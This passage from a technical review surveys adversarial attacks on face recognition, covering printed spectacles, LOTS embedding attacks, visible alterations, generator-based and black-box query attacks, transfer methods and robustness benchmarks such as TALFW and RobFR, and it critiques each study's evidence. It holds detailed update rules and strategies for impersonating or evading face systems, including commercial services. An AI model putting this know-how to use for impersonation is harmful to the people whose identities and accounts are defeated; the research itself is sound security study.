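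The 2019 study also tested attacks limited to few pixels and a tight norm bound. If every pixel value had equal influence on the score, an attacker confined to 6.5% of the picture would have to change each value about 15 times as much as one who could use all of it. When changes to digital frames were limited to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 31 steps out of 255, impersonation succeeded in 3% to 13% of attempts, depending on the network. When the limit was 0.47, or about 120 steps, it succeeded in 78% to 100%. Changes that large are plainly visible, so the attack relied on people taking theAI-generated frames for unusual glasses. In a survey of 301 people, participants judged 34% of the printed 2016 patterns to be real spectacle designs, compared with 61% of the patterns that came from real spectacles.

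In two smaller experiments from 2016, the researchers attacked systems other than networks whose parameters they had. They trained a 10-person recogniser on Face++, a commercial service that returned only its three best guesses with confidence scores. A search guided by those scores found digital spectacles that worked for all four attacker-target pairs tested, after an average of 25 to 134 queries per pair. The researchers also hid faces from the Viola-Jones detector, an older program that finds faces without a deep network, in 19 of 20 photographs. The changes were often noticeable, averaging 16 steps per pixel summed over the three colours.

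### Moving the embedding to a target

Sharif and colleagues attacked classifiers that output identity labels. Verification systems compare embeddings instead, and Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, asked whether this makes them harder to fool. Their method, layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS), changes the attacker's photograph until its embedding is close to a chosen vector t, such as the embedding of the person to be impersonated.

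At each step k, the attacker computes the gradient of half the squared distance between the current embedding and the target,

g = ∇ ½‖t − f(x′ₖ)‖²

and then moves the image against it:

x′ₖ₊₁ = clip(x′ₖ − g / max|g|)

The attacker divides g by its largest absolute entry, so the most influential pixel value moves by one step out of 255 and the rest move less, in proportion to their influence. If the largest entry is 0.02 and another is 0.005, the first value moves by 1 and the second by 0.25. Sign-based methods would move both by the same amount. Image files store whole numbers, so the attacker keeps an unrounded working copy for the next update and tests a rounded copy on the system.

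The search stops as soon as the system accepts the rounded copy. LOTS therefore has no norm bound, and the attacker learns the size of the change only after the attack has worked. Rozsa and colleagues counted any search that reached 500 steps as a failure, but 500 steps are enough to take a pixel value from 0 to 255, so this limit hardly restricts how much the image can change. They judged the finished pictures with PASS, a similarity score where 1 means identical.

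They tested LOTS on VGG Face. For each of its 2,622 celebrities, they averaged the embeddings of up to 50 photographs into a template. They then compared about 130,000 other photographs with every template, which gave about 341 million comparisons between different people. They set thresholds so that one in 1,000 of these comparisons was a false match. One system used the Euclidean distance between embeddings, and another used cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine distance threshold was 0.1544, which corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees, less than half the angle of ArcFace's threshold in RobFR.

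Twelve people served as attackers, with one photograph each. Six were celebrities from VGG Face's training collection, and six were not in it. Each attacker tried to impersonate every celebrity in the collection, for a total of more than 31,000 attempts per system. On the complete classifier, raising the score of the target's label worked in about 98.4% of attempts, and moving the embedding towards the target's template worked in about 98.3%. On the two systems that compare embeddings, every attempt succeeded.

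Those attempts also changed the images less noticeably. For all six outsiders, the average PASS score was highest on the cosine system, at 0.989 to 0.996. The differences in PASS are tiny but consistent across attackers and statistically significant. The cosine system was easier to fool even though it was the more accurate of the two on unaltered photographs.

Rozsa and colleagues conclude that comparing embeddings is less robust than using the complete classifier. Their experiment does not fully support this, because fooling the classifier required more than fooling a comparison. An altered photograph had to score higher for the target than for 2,621 other people to fool the classifier, but it only had to cross a threshold that one stranger in 1,000 crosses with an unaltered photograph to fool a comparison. At that rate, an unaltered photograph of an outsider would match two or three of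 the 2,622 templates by chance. A stricter threshold would require larger changes and might close the gap in robustness. The researchers expected LOTS to succeed at stricter thresholds too, but they left open whether people would then notice the changes.

On the classifier, each attacker failed to impersonate 41 to 45 targets, and these were largely the same people for every attacker. Rozsa and colleagues call them "goats", a term that *SHEEP, GOATS, LAMBS and WOLVES* (Doddington, Liggett and colleagues, 1998) uses for people whom a voice recognition system has trouble recognising. Rozsa and colleagues suspect that VGG Face was poor at recognising these celebrities even in ordinary photographs. The attackers always succeeded in impersonating the same celebrities on the systems that compare embeddings, so the difficulty probably came from the classification layer and not from moving the embedding.

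The size of the change needed also varied between attackers. The system recognized the photographs of Halle Berry and Ewan McGregor as other people after unusually small changes, which makes the two actors "wolves", people whom a system readily accepts as someone else. Hugh Laurie's photograph needed some of the largest changes. Rozsa and colleagues think that a face close to the average starts out more similar to everyone else's, so it needs less change than a distinctive one. They used only one photograph per person, so they could not separate the effect of the face from that of the photograph. They saw no consistent difference between attackers who were in the training set and those who were not.

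Günther has since used LOTS to find which regions of a photograph a face match depends on. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) runs the LOTS update to lower the similarity between two photographs of a face, then blurs the resulting pixel changes into a map of those regions. Zhang and Günther also traced single positions in a network's internal grid of features back to the photograph. In deeper face networks, positions at the top of the grid drew on the centre of the face instead of the matching area at the top of the photograph. This undermines popular explanation methods that assume each position corresponds to the patch of image at the same location.

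### Visible damage and learned perturbations

An attacker may not need gradients. In *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018) tested crude, easily visible alterations that require no knowledge of the model. They drew thin black lines across the picture, flipped high-order bits in randomly chosen pixels, or covered the brow, the eyes or the beard area. Flipping the highest of a pixel value's eight bits changes the value by 128, and flipping the next two changes it by 64 and 32.

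The researchers tested these alterations on four deep networks and on a commercial matcher that, by their account, did not use deep learning. One test collection, PaSC, had 4,688 photographs of 293 people, many of them low-resolution. The other, MEDS, had 858 photographs of 518 people. In each test, the researchers altered a random half of the photographs and measured the genuine accept rate at a false match rate of 1%. These are the results on PaSC, in per cent.

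| System | Unaltered | Grid lines | Bit noise | Brow covered | Eyes covered | Beard area covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial matcher | 40.3 | 24.3 | 19.1 | 13.0 | 0 | 6.2 |
| OpenFace | 39.4 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 6.5 | 22.6 |
| VGG-Face | 54.3 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 24.0 |
| LightCNN | 60.1 | 24.6 | 29.5 | 31.9 | 24.4 | 38.1 |
| L-CSSE | 61.2 | 43.1 | 36.9 | 29.4 | 39.1 | 39.8 |

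VGG-Face almost stopped working under grid lines, falling by 51.1 points. (The discussion in the paper gives the drop as 28.1 points, but that is the figure for MEDS, where VGG-Face went from 78.4% to 50.3%.)

Failures to recognise the altered faces cannot fully explain a rate as low as 3.2%. With a random half of the photographs altered, about a quarter of the pairs contained no altered photograph. If VGG-Face had still accepted 54.3% of those pairs, the overall rate would have been at least about 14%. The threshold must therefore have become stricter, probably because the network gave photographs of different people higher similarity scores when both had grid lines. Holding false matches at 1% then meant rejecting more genuine pairs. The commercial matcher's 0% with covered eyes suggests the same effect.

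Goswami and colleagues also tried two kinds of learned perturbation on VGG-Face. DeepFool searches for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier label it differently, and a universal perturbation is a single pattern computed to fool a network on many images. On PaSC, the visible alterations hurt performance about as much as these nearly invisible ones. On MEDS, which has better photographs, the learned perturbations had very little effect.

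Learned perturbations are still important, because they achieved a similar drop with far smaller changes and stronger attacks were available. Both methods were designed to fool classifiers, whereas Goswami and colleagues measured comparisons between faces. LOTS had already succeeded every time against VGG Face's embeddings with changes that were hard to see.

The study makes the broader claim that deep networks lose more accuracy than the commercial matcher. Under grid lines on PaSC, every deep network did lose more percentage points than the matcher, which lost 16.0, though L-CSSE lost only 18.1. But the matcher started from a much lower rate and kept 60% of it, while L-CSSE kept 70% of its own. Under bit noise on MEDS, L-CSSE lost 5.7 points and the matcher lost 9.6.

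Covering part of the face produced a different ranking. The commercial matcher accepted no genuine pairs on either collection when the eyes were covered, while the deep networks still accepted between 6.5% and 39.1%. Covering the beard area cut the matcher's acceptance rate on PaSC from 40.3% to 6.2%, a larger drop than for any deep network. On MEDS, covering the beard area did not reduce the matcher's rate, and covering the brow lowered it by only 5.1 points, far less than for the deep networks. The results support the narrower conclusion that OpenFace and VGG-Face were unusually sensitive to grid lines and noise on poor photographs. A single commercial product with low starting accuracy is also a weak basis for judging systems that don't use deep learning.

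### An early detector and repair

The same study proposed a defence in two parts. The detector relies on the idea that altered photographs produce unusual activity inside the network. Goswami and colleagues ran 40,000 ordinary face photographs through the network and recorded the average response of each layer. For a new photograph, they measured how far each layer's response was from its average, using the Canberra distance

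Σ |a − b| / (|a| + |b|)

where a is a single response to the new photograph, b is the average for that response, and the sum runs over the whole layer. VGG-Face has 20 intermediate layers, so each photograph yields 20 distances. A simple classifier, trained on 10,000 altered and 10,000 unaltered photographs, then decides from these numbers whether someone has tampered with the picture.

On PaSC, the detector built on VGG-Face was right at least 99.7% of the time for every visible alteration. On MEDS, it was right 84% to 87% of the time, and the version built on LightCNN dropped to 68.4% for grid lines, where guessing would give 50%. Very dark or very bright photographs caused false alarms. The detector was trained on the same five kinds of alteration it was tested on, so these figures are little evidence of how it would handle a new kind.

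Those results are even weaker evidence about an attacker who knows that the detector is there. Sharif and colleagues tested that case in their 2019 study with a different detector, which also used VGG Face's internal responses and made no errors on its own test set. When they designed digital spectacles to fool both the detector and the face network, dodging still succeeded every time, and impersonation succeeded in at least 90% of attempts.

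The second part of the defence, which Goswami and colleagues call selective dropout, tries to recognise the person despite the alterations. They found the filters that the alterations disturbed most by comparing each filter's responses to the altered and original photographs. They then switched off a share of those filters in the worst-affected layers and smoothed the photograph with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The genuine accept rate of VGG-Face on altered PaSC photographs rose from 14.6% to 24.8%, compared with a normal 54.3%. LightCNN on MEDS gained the most, rising from 41.6% to 61.3%, compared with a normal 89.3%. Across both networks and both collections, the repair recovered between about a fifth and two fifths of the lost accuracy.

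### Generators instead of searches

LOTS and the spectacles both required a new search for each attack, and the search for the spectacles could take more than four hours on a laptop. *Attacks on State-of-the-Art Face Recognition using Attentional Adversarial Attack Generative Network* (Song, Wu and Yang, 2018) introduced A3GN, which instead trains a network, called a generator, in advance. The generator can then alter any face photograph in a single pass.

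During training, an encoder summarises photographs of the target and passes the summary to the generator along with the attacker's photograph. Another network penalises results that don't look like real photographs. The face recognition model supplies a further loss, equal to one minus the cosine between the embeddings of the altered photograph and the target. The last loss term is the error when a second generator reconstructs the original photograph from the altered one, which discourages the first generator from changing the photograph too much.

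Song and colleagues had full access to ArcFace and counted two faces as a match only if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.45, a much stricter threshold than the 0.284 in RobFR. Their generator altered the photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild so that about 99% matched the target. The average cosine similarity to the target rose from about 0.03 to 0.56. Most of the altered photographs no longer matched their originals, with an average similarity of 0.16.

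These changes were not small by the researchers' own measure. Only about 5% of the altered photographs scored above 0.9 on structural similarity, an index that equals 1 for identical images. Song and colleagues objected that the index doesn't match human judgement very well, but they also observed that the altered faces had picked up some of the look of the target's nose and eyes. A3GN is therefore an imperfect example of a pixel-space attack. It sets every pixel value, but part of its success may come from making the attacker look slightly like the target.

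A3GN was also less flexible than a search, because each trained generator could impersonate only one person. It had a much weaker effect on three models that weren't used in its training, and an outside test found even lower success rates. In *AdvFaces* (2019), Deb, Zhang and Jain measured A3GN's impersonation success at 17% on ArcFace and at 15% and 10% on two commercial matchers, with an average structural similarity of 0.69. They used a looser threshold, a cosine of 0.28 for ArcFace, which should have made impersonation easier. But they also drew their targets at random for each of ten rounds, so differences in how the two groups trained and used the generator may explain part of the gap.

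### The state of the evidence in 2018

By the end of 2018, an attacker who had a network's parameters could expect to fool it almost every time, whether the network classified faces into a fixed list of people or compared embeddings. Attackers didn't need to appear in the training data or resemble their targets.

Much of this evidence, however, came from a single network, VGG Face. Sharif and colleagues used it as their main target, Rozsa and colleagues used it as their only one, and Goswami and colleagues used it for all their tests of how much learned perturbations reduce accuracy. Its successors LightCNN and L-CSSE both beat it on every collection of unaltered images in the 2018 comparison. Of the four studies, only A3GN attacked ArcFace, and its changes to the images were often large.

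The four studies also had no common measure for the size of a change. One reported average steps per pixel, another PASS and another structural similarity. None fixed a norm bound and counted how many whole-face attacks succeeded within it. Nobody could therefore tell from these results whether one face model was more robust than another. None of the studies asked human viewers whether they noticed the noise.

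The match thresholds were looser than a bank or a phone maker would accept. Rozsa and colleagues allowed one false match in 1,000, and Goswami and colleagues allowed one in 100. Nobody had measured how much larger the pixel changes would have to be to impersonate someone at a threshold that allows one false match in a million.

The researchers had done little testing on models whose parameters the attacker doesn't know. They had attacked only four pairs of faces on Face++, using repeated queries, and A3GN had worked poorly on other networks. Their only evidence of how a camera would affect whole-face noise was a measurement of printing error. Goswami and colleagues had tried to repair existing networks, but none of the four studies tested an attack on a face model trained to withstand adversarial examples.

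## Do the attacks work on models the attacker cannot inspect?

An attacker without the target's parameters can query the target with many altered photographs and learn from its answers, or can alter a photograph to fool a surrogate model and rely on the attack transferring to the target. Queries give information about the actual target, but they cost money, and an operator may notice thousands of nearly identical comparisons. A transferred photograph needs only one submission, but the attacker doesn't know beforehand whether it will work.

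### Searching with yes-or-no answers

Some services return a similarity score, which Sharif and colleagues used in 2016 to guide their attack on Face++. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) studies a harder case, in which the system reveals only whether it judges two photographs to show the same person. Most small changes to a photograph don't change that answer, so the attacker can't use them to estimate a gradient.

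Their attack starts from an image that already gets the wrong answer. For impersonation, this is the target's own photograph, and for dodging it is random noise. The attacker then moves the image towards their own photograph x in small steps. Each step proposes

x′ₖ₊₁ = x′ₖ + z + μ(x − x′ₖ)

where z is random noise and μ sets how strongly the image is pulled towards x. The attacker keeps the new image only if it is closer to x and the system still gives the wrong answer. The attack has therefore succeeded from the start, and further queries only make the change smaller.

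The pull towards x is necessary because a random direction in 37,632 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the direction of x. Dong and colleagues prove that, for a given distance and noise level, the chance that noise alone brings the image closer to x is at most proportional to 1/n², where n is the number of pixel values. They raise μ when more than a fifth of recent steps have succeeded and lower it when fewer have. To save queries, they draw the noise on a 45 by 45 grid and enlarge it to the size of the picture, which cuts the values to search from 37,632 to 6,075. Each step changes only a twentieth of these values, favouring those that helped in earlier steps.

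Dong and colleagues tested the attack on 500 pairs for dodging and 500 for impersonation from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). The table gives the root-mean-square change per pixel value for ArcFace, on the scale from 0 to 255, converted from their averages. The last column is for the boundary attack, an older method that also starts from an image that already fools the model.

| Queries | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation, boundary attack |
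|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 36.1 |
| 5,000 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 24.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

In RobFR, iterative impersonation attacks with full access to ArcFace needed a median change of 0.66 on the same scale. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different pairs and summary statistics, but it suggests that 100,000 yes-or-no answers from a model almost make up for not having its parameters.

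Dong and colleagues also attacked a face verification service run by Tencent, using 10 pairs of different people and at most 10,000 queries per pair. They chose to count a similarity score above 90 as a match. Their attack changed the photographs by 12.9 steps on average, compared with 32.6 for the boundary attack, but this was still about eight times the change needed to fool ArcFace after the same number of queries. On ArcFace, they judged that altered photographs became indistinguishable from the originals after about 2,000 queries, when the change would have been smaller than 12 steps. The changes that fooled Tencent's service were therefore probably visible.

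Zhong and Deng object that a target system can easily detect so many queries. Detection is less of an obstacle when a company builds its login system on a public recognition service, because the attacker can open an account with the same service and send the queries there. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) used this approach against systems built on Amazon Rekognition for no more than $100. However, it used the responses to assemble a set of faces likely to match other people, not to compute small pixel changes.

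### Why changes overfit the surrogate

Zhong and Deng assumed the attacker gets one attempt and no queries. Without momentum, their feature-level attack transferred unreliably, with success rates from 5% to 66% depending on the pair of networks.

When Zhong and Deng increased the number of steps from 13 to 1,500, the altered photograph's embedding kept moving closer to the target's on the surrogate, but the success rate on other models hardly changed. The extra steps fitted the photograph to peculiarities of the surrogate's parameters, much as a network can fit its training photographs so closely that it does badly on new ones. Attackers can respond by varying the surrogate, as developers vary the training photographs.

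Momentum helps by averaging out some of the peculiarities of individual steps. Another method randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the picture before computing each gradient, so that the change has to work on many versions of the picture. A third method, an ensemble attack, computes the gradient from several surrogate models at once.

Zhong and Deng added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the surrogate. At each step, they draw a mask M of zeros and ones for every convolutional layer, the kind of layer that scans the image for local patterns. They then replace the layer's output o with

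M ⊙ o

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. For most of their networks, each entry of M is zero with a probability of 0.1. They use the same mask when computing the gradient and draw a new one for the next step. Over 1,500 steps, the attacker thus uses 1,500 slightly different networks without having to train any of them. If the probability is too low, the networks are nearly identical. If it is too high, they can no longer recognise faces and their gradients are useless.

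The researchers called this method DFANet and measured the distance to the target for 100 pairs during the attack. On the surrogate, the distance now fluctuated and ended higher than in the plain attack. On three other networks it ended lower, as expected if DFANet reduces overfitting.

The next table shows impersonation success when the surrogate was trained with softmax, the ordinary classification loss, and the target with ArcFace's margin. Both models had the same design and training photographs. The pixel limit was 10 and the threshold allowed one false match in 1,000, as in the comparison of losses.

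| Method | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Plain feature-level attack | 24.4% | 67.9% |
| With momentum | 44.2% | 91.0% |
| With momentum and random transformations | 87.2% | 92.6% |

The gains from these methods overlap. Dropout added 43.5 points to the plain attack but only 5.3 to the attack that already used momentum and random transformations. In a separate test of the latter attack, adding dropout lowered the success rate when the attack ran for few steps and raised it only after many more.

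Success also depended on which models the attacker and the target used. The success rate from the ArcFace-trained network to the softmax-trained one rose from 6.4% to 82.6%. With the full combination, changes computed on a ResNet-50 network worked 99.7% of the time on SENet-50, which has a similar design. Changes computed on MobileNet, a small network made for phones, worked 64.8% of the time on the much larger Inception-ResNet, up from 4.2% with the plain attack. All these thresholds are somewhat uncertain because Zhong and Deng set them on LFW, where 3,000 pairs show different people, so a rate of one false match in 1,000 is based on just three pairs.

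They had better thresholds for Face++, which reports its own. For this test they used an ensemble of three networks trained on MS-Celeb-1M with different losses. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, the attack succeeded on 68.5% of pairs without dropout and 73.7% with it. At one in 1,000, the rate with dropout was 88.4%, so making the threshold a hundred times stricter lowered the success rate by less than 15 percentage points. The one in 100,000 threshold is looser than the one in a million that Apple claims for Face ID, but far stricter than the thresholds in the studies up to 2018.

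### A test set of transferable attacks

Zhong and Deng then used these methods to make a public test set, Transferable Adversarial LFW (TALFW). The standard LFW pairs involve 7,701 photographs. The researchers looked for the smallest set of these that would cover as many pairs as possible, and altered 4,069. They computed the changes on aligned faces, using private surrogate models, and then mapped them back into the original 250 by 250 pixel pictures, so a tester can run TALFW on any system that accepts ordinary LFW photographs.

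These are the accuracies that Zhong and Deng measured, in per cent.

| System | LFW | TALFW |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, smaller model (MobileNet) | 99.4 | 50.8 |
| SphereFace | 99.3 | 62.5 |
| ArcFace, larger model (ResNet-100) | 99.8 | 63.5 |
| Center-loss | 98.8 | 70.7 |
| VGGFace2 | 99.4 | 71.5 |
| Amazon | 99.5 | 69.3 |
| Microsoft | 98.1 | 70.9 |
| Baidu | 97.7 | 72.1 |
| Face++ | 97.0 | 73.9 |
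| Four services combined | 99.7 | 72.3 |

Half the pairs show the same person, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the smaller ArcFace model did barely better. The LFW protocol chooses the threshold that best separates one part of the pairs and applies it to the rest. On TALFW, this fits the threshold to the altered photographs, so an accuracy of 70% does not mean that 30% of the attacks worked. The accuracies probably understate the damage to a system with a fixed threshold.

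The four commercial services did better than most of the open models, perhaps because they resembled the private surrogates less. But combining the four services' scores gave a lower accuracy than Face++ alone. Combining them should have corrected many mistakes if the services had made those mistakes on different pairs, so much of the weakness seems to have been common to all four, although different companies built them.

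### Making many surrogates from one

In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2024) retrain the surrogate to get more varied versions of it, whereas dropout varies a network that has already finished training. Their method, diverse parameters augmentation, appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025.

Publishers of face models often leave out the classification layer, so the researchers attach a new one with random parameters. They then train two copies of the network on an additional collection of faces, one starting from the published parameters and the other from random ones. They train each copy for 35 passes through the collection and save snapshots along the way. Their selection rule gives 17 surrogates with the published model.

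The attack uses all 17 together. After the first step, it also shifts each surrogate's internal features slightly to make the attacker's task harder. A change to the image that still succeeds is more likely to work on an unfamiliar model.

The researchers used 200 steps, a pixel limit of 10 and a false match rate of one in 1,000. The original surrogate was MobileFace, a compact face model. These are the impersonation rates on LFW for three target models.

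| Method | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feature-level attack | 5.3% | 73.4% | 7.5% |
| Dropout (DFANet) | 7.0% | 86.4% | 11.9% |
| Random transformations | 18.4% | 97.3% | 32.9% |
| Diverse parameters augmentation | 67.7% | 98.2% | 90.8% |

Most of the gain on FaceNet came from the number and variety of surrogates. Three surrogates (the published model and the final version of each copy) reached 33.6%. Using all 17 raised this to 67.9%, and adding the handicap raised it to 90.8%.

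The table does not compare methods with equal resources. Diverse parameters augmentation used 17 networks and an extra set of training photographs, while the other methods used one network. DFANet also ran for 200 steps instead of the 1,500 in its own paper, and without the momentum and random transformations that Zhong and Deng combined with it. Zhou and colleagues did include another method that uses many snapshots, LGV, but it reached only 19.6% on IRSE50, compared with 73.4% for the plain attack with a single surrogate. They attribute this to LGV picking one snapshot at random for each step. Whatever the cause, such a weak result makes LGV a poor baseline. An ordinary ensemble of several ready-made face models would be a fairer one.

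The new method's advantage was also smaller when FaceNet was the original surrogate. It reached between 42.6% and 65.0% on the three other models, while the best competing method on each reached between 29.1% and 44.8%.

### Matching someone else while still matching oneself

An impostor usually wants to be taken for the target and also not be recognised as themselves. With an object classifier, achieving the first also achieves the second, because an image labelled "cat" is no longer labelled "dog". But a face recognition system compares a photograph with each person separately, so the same photograph can match both the target and the impostor.

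The earlier example of a woman and a stranger, whose embeddings are 87 degrees apart, shows how. ArcFace's threshold in RobFR is 73.5 degrees. If an attack moves the woman's embedding straight towards the stranger's, her altered photograph starts to match the stranger after 13.5 degrees and stops matching her original photograph after 73.5 degrees. Between those two points, it matches both. A stricter threshold narrows this range, and with a threshold below 43.5 degrees, half the angle between the two embeddings, no photograph can match both people.

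*Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured how often impersonation attacks also achieve dodging. With full access to MobileFace, an impersonation attack that used random transformations also achieved dodging 99.2% of the time, because the attacker could push the embedding far past the point where it first matched the target. When transferred to IR152 and FaceNet, the same photographs achieved impersonation in 25.6% of attempts on average, but dodging in only 2.2% of attempts on IR152 and 18.2% on FaceNet.

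Their dodging loss uses the attacker's original photograph as the reference, which makes the test demanding. A real system would usually hold a different photograph of the attacker, whose embedding is already some distance from the original's, so the attack would need to move the embedding less to break the match.

To improve dodging without losing impersonation, the researchers first minimise a weighted sum:

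λ‖f(x′) − f(xᵗ)‖² − ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

Here x is the attacker's original photograph and xᵗ is the target's. The first term draws the embedding towards the target's, and the second pushes it away from the attacker's. Adversarial Pruning then removes the smallest pixel changes, which contribute least, and computes new changes for those pixels with a lower λ, which favours dodging.

The weighted sum alone raised dodging to 3.9% on IR152 and 26.5% on FaceNet. Pruning raised it further, to 7.3% and 36.4%, while impersonation stayed at about 26%. Even with the improved method, most of the transferred photographs still matched the attacker. An attack with a high impersonation rate can get past a login that checks one claimed identity, but the rate is little evidence that a watchlist search would miss the attacker.

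### Do the reported gains survive equal settings?

Researchers who propose a transfer method usually test rival methods themselves, and may not get the best results from them. In the tests for *Ulixes* (2020), a tool that alters photographs to protect people from face recognition, the competing tools Fawkes and Face-Off failed to transfer to any model. This shows how fragile transfer can be, but the result comes from a competitor, and *Ulixes* itself suggested that resizing the pictures might have weakened the changes.

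Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than 100 transfer methods and compared those within each category under common settings. They tested object classifiers, not face models. For attacks that only had to cause some wrong answer, they used 1,000 images and 10 steps, changed each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255, and usually computed the changes on a single surrogate network, ResNet-50. They averaged success over 13 models and defences, including the surrogate.

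The main ideas still worked. Repeated steps alone had an average success rate of 27.7%, which rose to 38.3% with momentum and to 49.6% when random resizing and padding were also added. The best method in the tables for this kind of attack combines many transformations with random changes to the image, and it averaged 91.2%.

Many methods presented as improvements did not outperform earlier ones. A 2021 method that corrects each gradient using the gradients of nearby images averaged 52.7%, and several later methods of the same type scored lower. One of them, AI-FGTM, averaged 36.3%, less than momentum alone. Wang and colleagues attribute such cases to unfair comparisons in earlier papers.

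Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that dropout is a weak substitute for using different networks as surrogates. Ghost Networks, a method for object classifiers that uses dropout much as DFANet does, succeeded on 29.3% of images against PiT, a network not among the surrogates. Momentum alone reached 22.5%, and an ordinary ensemble of four different networks reached 52.6%. Wang and colleagues think the versions dropout creates are too similar.

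These rankings may not apply to impersonation, which requires one particular wrong answer. When attacks on an object classifier had to produce a chosen label, the method that had averaged 91.2% fell to 37.7%, while another averaged 56.6%.

Methods that work well on object classifiers do not always work well on face models. One method, which cuts the picture into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them, had an average success rate of 74.0% on object classifiers, compared with 49.6% for random resizing and padding. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with MobileFace as the surrogate, the same method succeeded 9.5% of the time on FaceNet, compared with 32.9% for random transformations of the whole picture. One possible reason is that face models receive aligned pictures, in which the eyes and mouth are always in about the same place, so shuffling produces pictures unlike those the model was trained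 on. But this can't be the full explanation, because with FaceNet as the surrogate, shuffling did better than whole-picture transformations on all three other models.

The evidence on face recognition supports the general finding that attacks transfer better when they use more varied gradients and surrogate models. It does not establish how much of the latest gain comes from a better method rather than from more networks, more training photographs or weaker baselines.

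### Commercial services since 2020

The clearest results on commercial services date from 2019 (the Tencent test) and 2020 (the TALFW and RobFR tests), and the companies may have replaced their models several times since then. There is no known published rerun of TALFW on later versions of the four services, although *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) used the set to compare defences.

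Later papers attacked commercial services in other ways. *Sibling-Attack* (2023) tested Face++ and Microsoft with a transfer method that also draws on tasks related to face recognition. *Flux-Guard* (2026) tested Face++ and Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud service, with images produced by a diffusion model. It reported high average confidence that the altered face belonged to the target, but an average doesn't show how many pairs passed the services' thresholds. A generated image can also differ from the original by far more than a few steps per pixel. The 2026 results are evidence that current services still have weaknesses, but they don't show whether the small pixel changes that worked in 2020 would work now.

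## Do more accurate or specially trained models resist?

Newer face recognition models make far fewer mistakes on ordinary photographs than the models in the early attack studies did. Greater accuracy might also make models more resistant to small pixel changes. Developers can also train or equip a model specifically to withstand attack. In RobFR, Yang and colleagues tested both possibilities on 15 ordinary models, 9 models with defences and 2 commercial services.

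### Fifteen ordinary models

The ordinary models differed in architecture (the arrangement of a network's layers) and in training loss. Four were public downloads. Six used the CosFace loss with different architectures, and five used the IResNet50 architecture with different losses.

Yang and colleagues measured how large a change each model withstood by raising ε until the attack on a pair of photographs succeeded, then repeatedly halving the interval to narrow down the smallest value that worked. If five pairs give smallest values of 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 2.4 and 9, the median is 1.5. The curve of success against budget plots the share of pairs whose smallest value is at most ε, so it is at 20% when ε is 1, 80% when ε is 4, and 100% only once ε reaches 9. Two models with the same median can have very different curves, because the median doesn't show how many pairs require a large change. Both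 measures can overstate a model's robustness but not understate it, since a better attack might find a smaller change that works.

These are the medians for white-box attacks on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The L-infinity figures are for attacks that take repeated steps. The L2 figures are for Carlini and Wagner's method and are averages per pixel value.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy | L-infinity, dodging | L-infinity, impersonation | L2, dodging | L2, impersonation |
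|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 27.9 | 99.2% | 1.17 | 1.31 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| SphereFace | 28.1 | 98.2% | 1.06 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| CosFace | 22.7 | 98.7% | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| ArcFace | 43.8 | 99.5% | 1.53 | 1.20 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| MobileFace | 1.2 | 99.5% | 1.44 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| MobileNet | 3.8 | 99.4% | 1.22 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.9 | 99.3% | 1.17 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
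| ShuffleNetV1 | 1.5 | 99.5% | 1.28 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 1.8 | 99.2% | 1.23 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| ResNet50 | 40.3 | 99.7% | 1.59 | 1.05 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| IResNet50, softmax loss | 43.6 | 99.6% | 1.66 | 1.41 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| IResNet50, SphereFace loss | 43.6 | 99.6% | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| IResNet50, AM-Softmax loss | 43.6 | 99.2% | 1.41 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| IResNet50, CosFace loss | 43.6 | 99.7% | 1.78 | 1.09 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
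| IResNet50, ArcFace loss | 43.6 | 99.7% | 1.72 | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

Every median under the L-infinity norm is below two steps. Yang and colleagues conclude that the accuracy gains from ArcFace and CosFace did not substantially improve robustness. The most direct evidence comes from the IResNet50 networks, where replacing the softmax loss with ArcFace's reduced errors on LFW from 0.4% to 0.3%. The median change needed for dodging rose slightly, from 1.66 to 1.72 steps, but the median change needed for impersonation fell from 1.41 to 1.25. Rozsa and colleagues had already found that comparing embeddings by cosine was more accurate but easier to fool than comparing them by distance.

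However, LFW accuracy barely distinguishes most of these models. Thirteen of the 15 score between 99.2% and 99.7%, a range of only 30 pairs in 6,000. Models with similar LFW scores may differ greatly in accuracy at the strict thresholds that banks use, and RobFR did not test whether models that are more accurate at those thresholds are also more robust.

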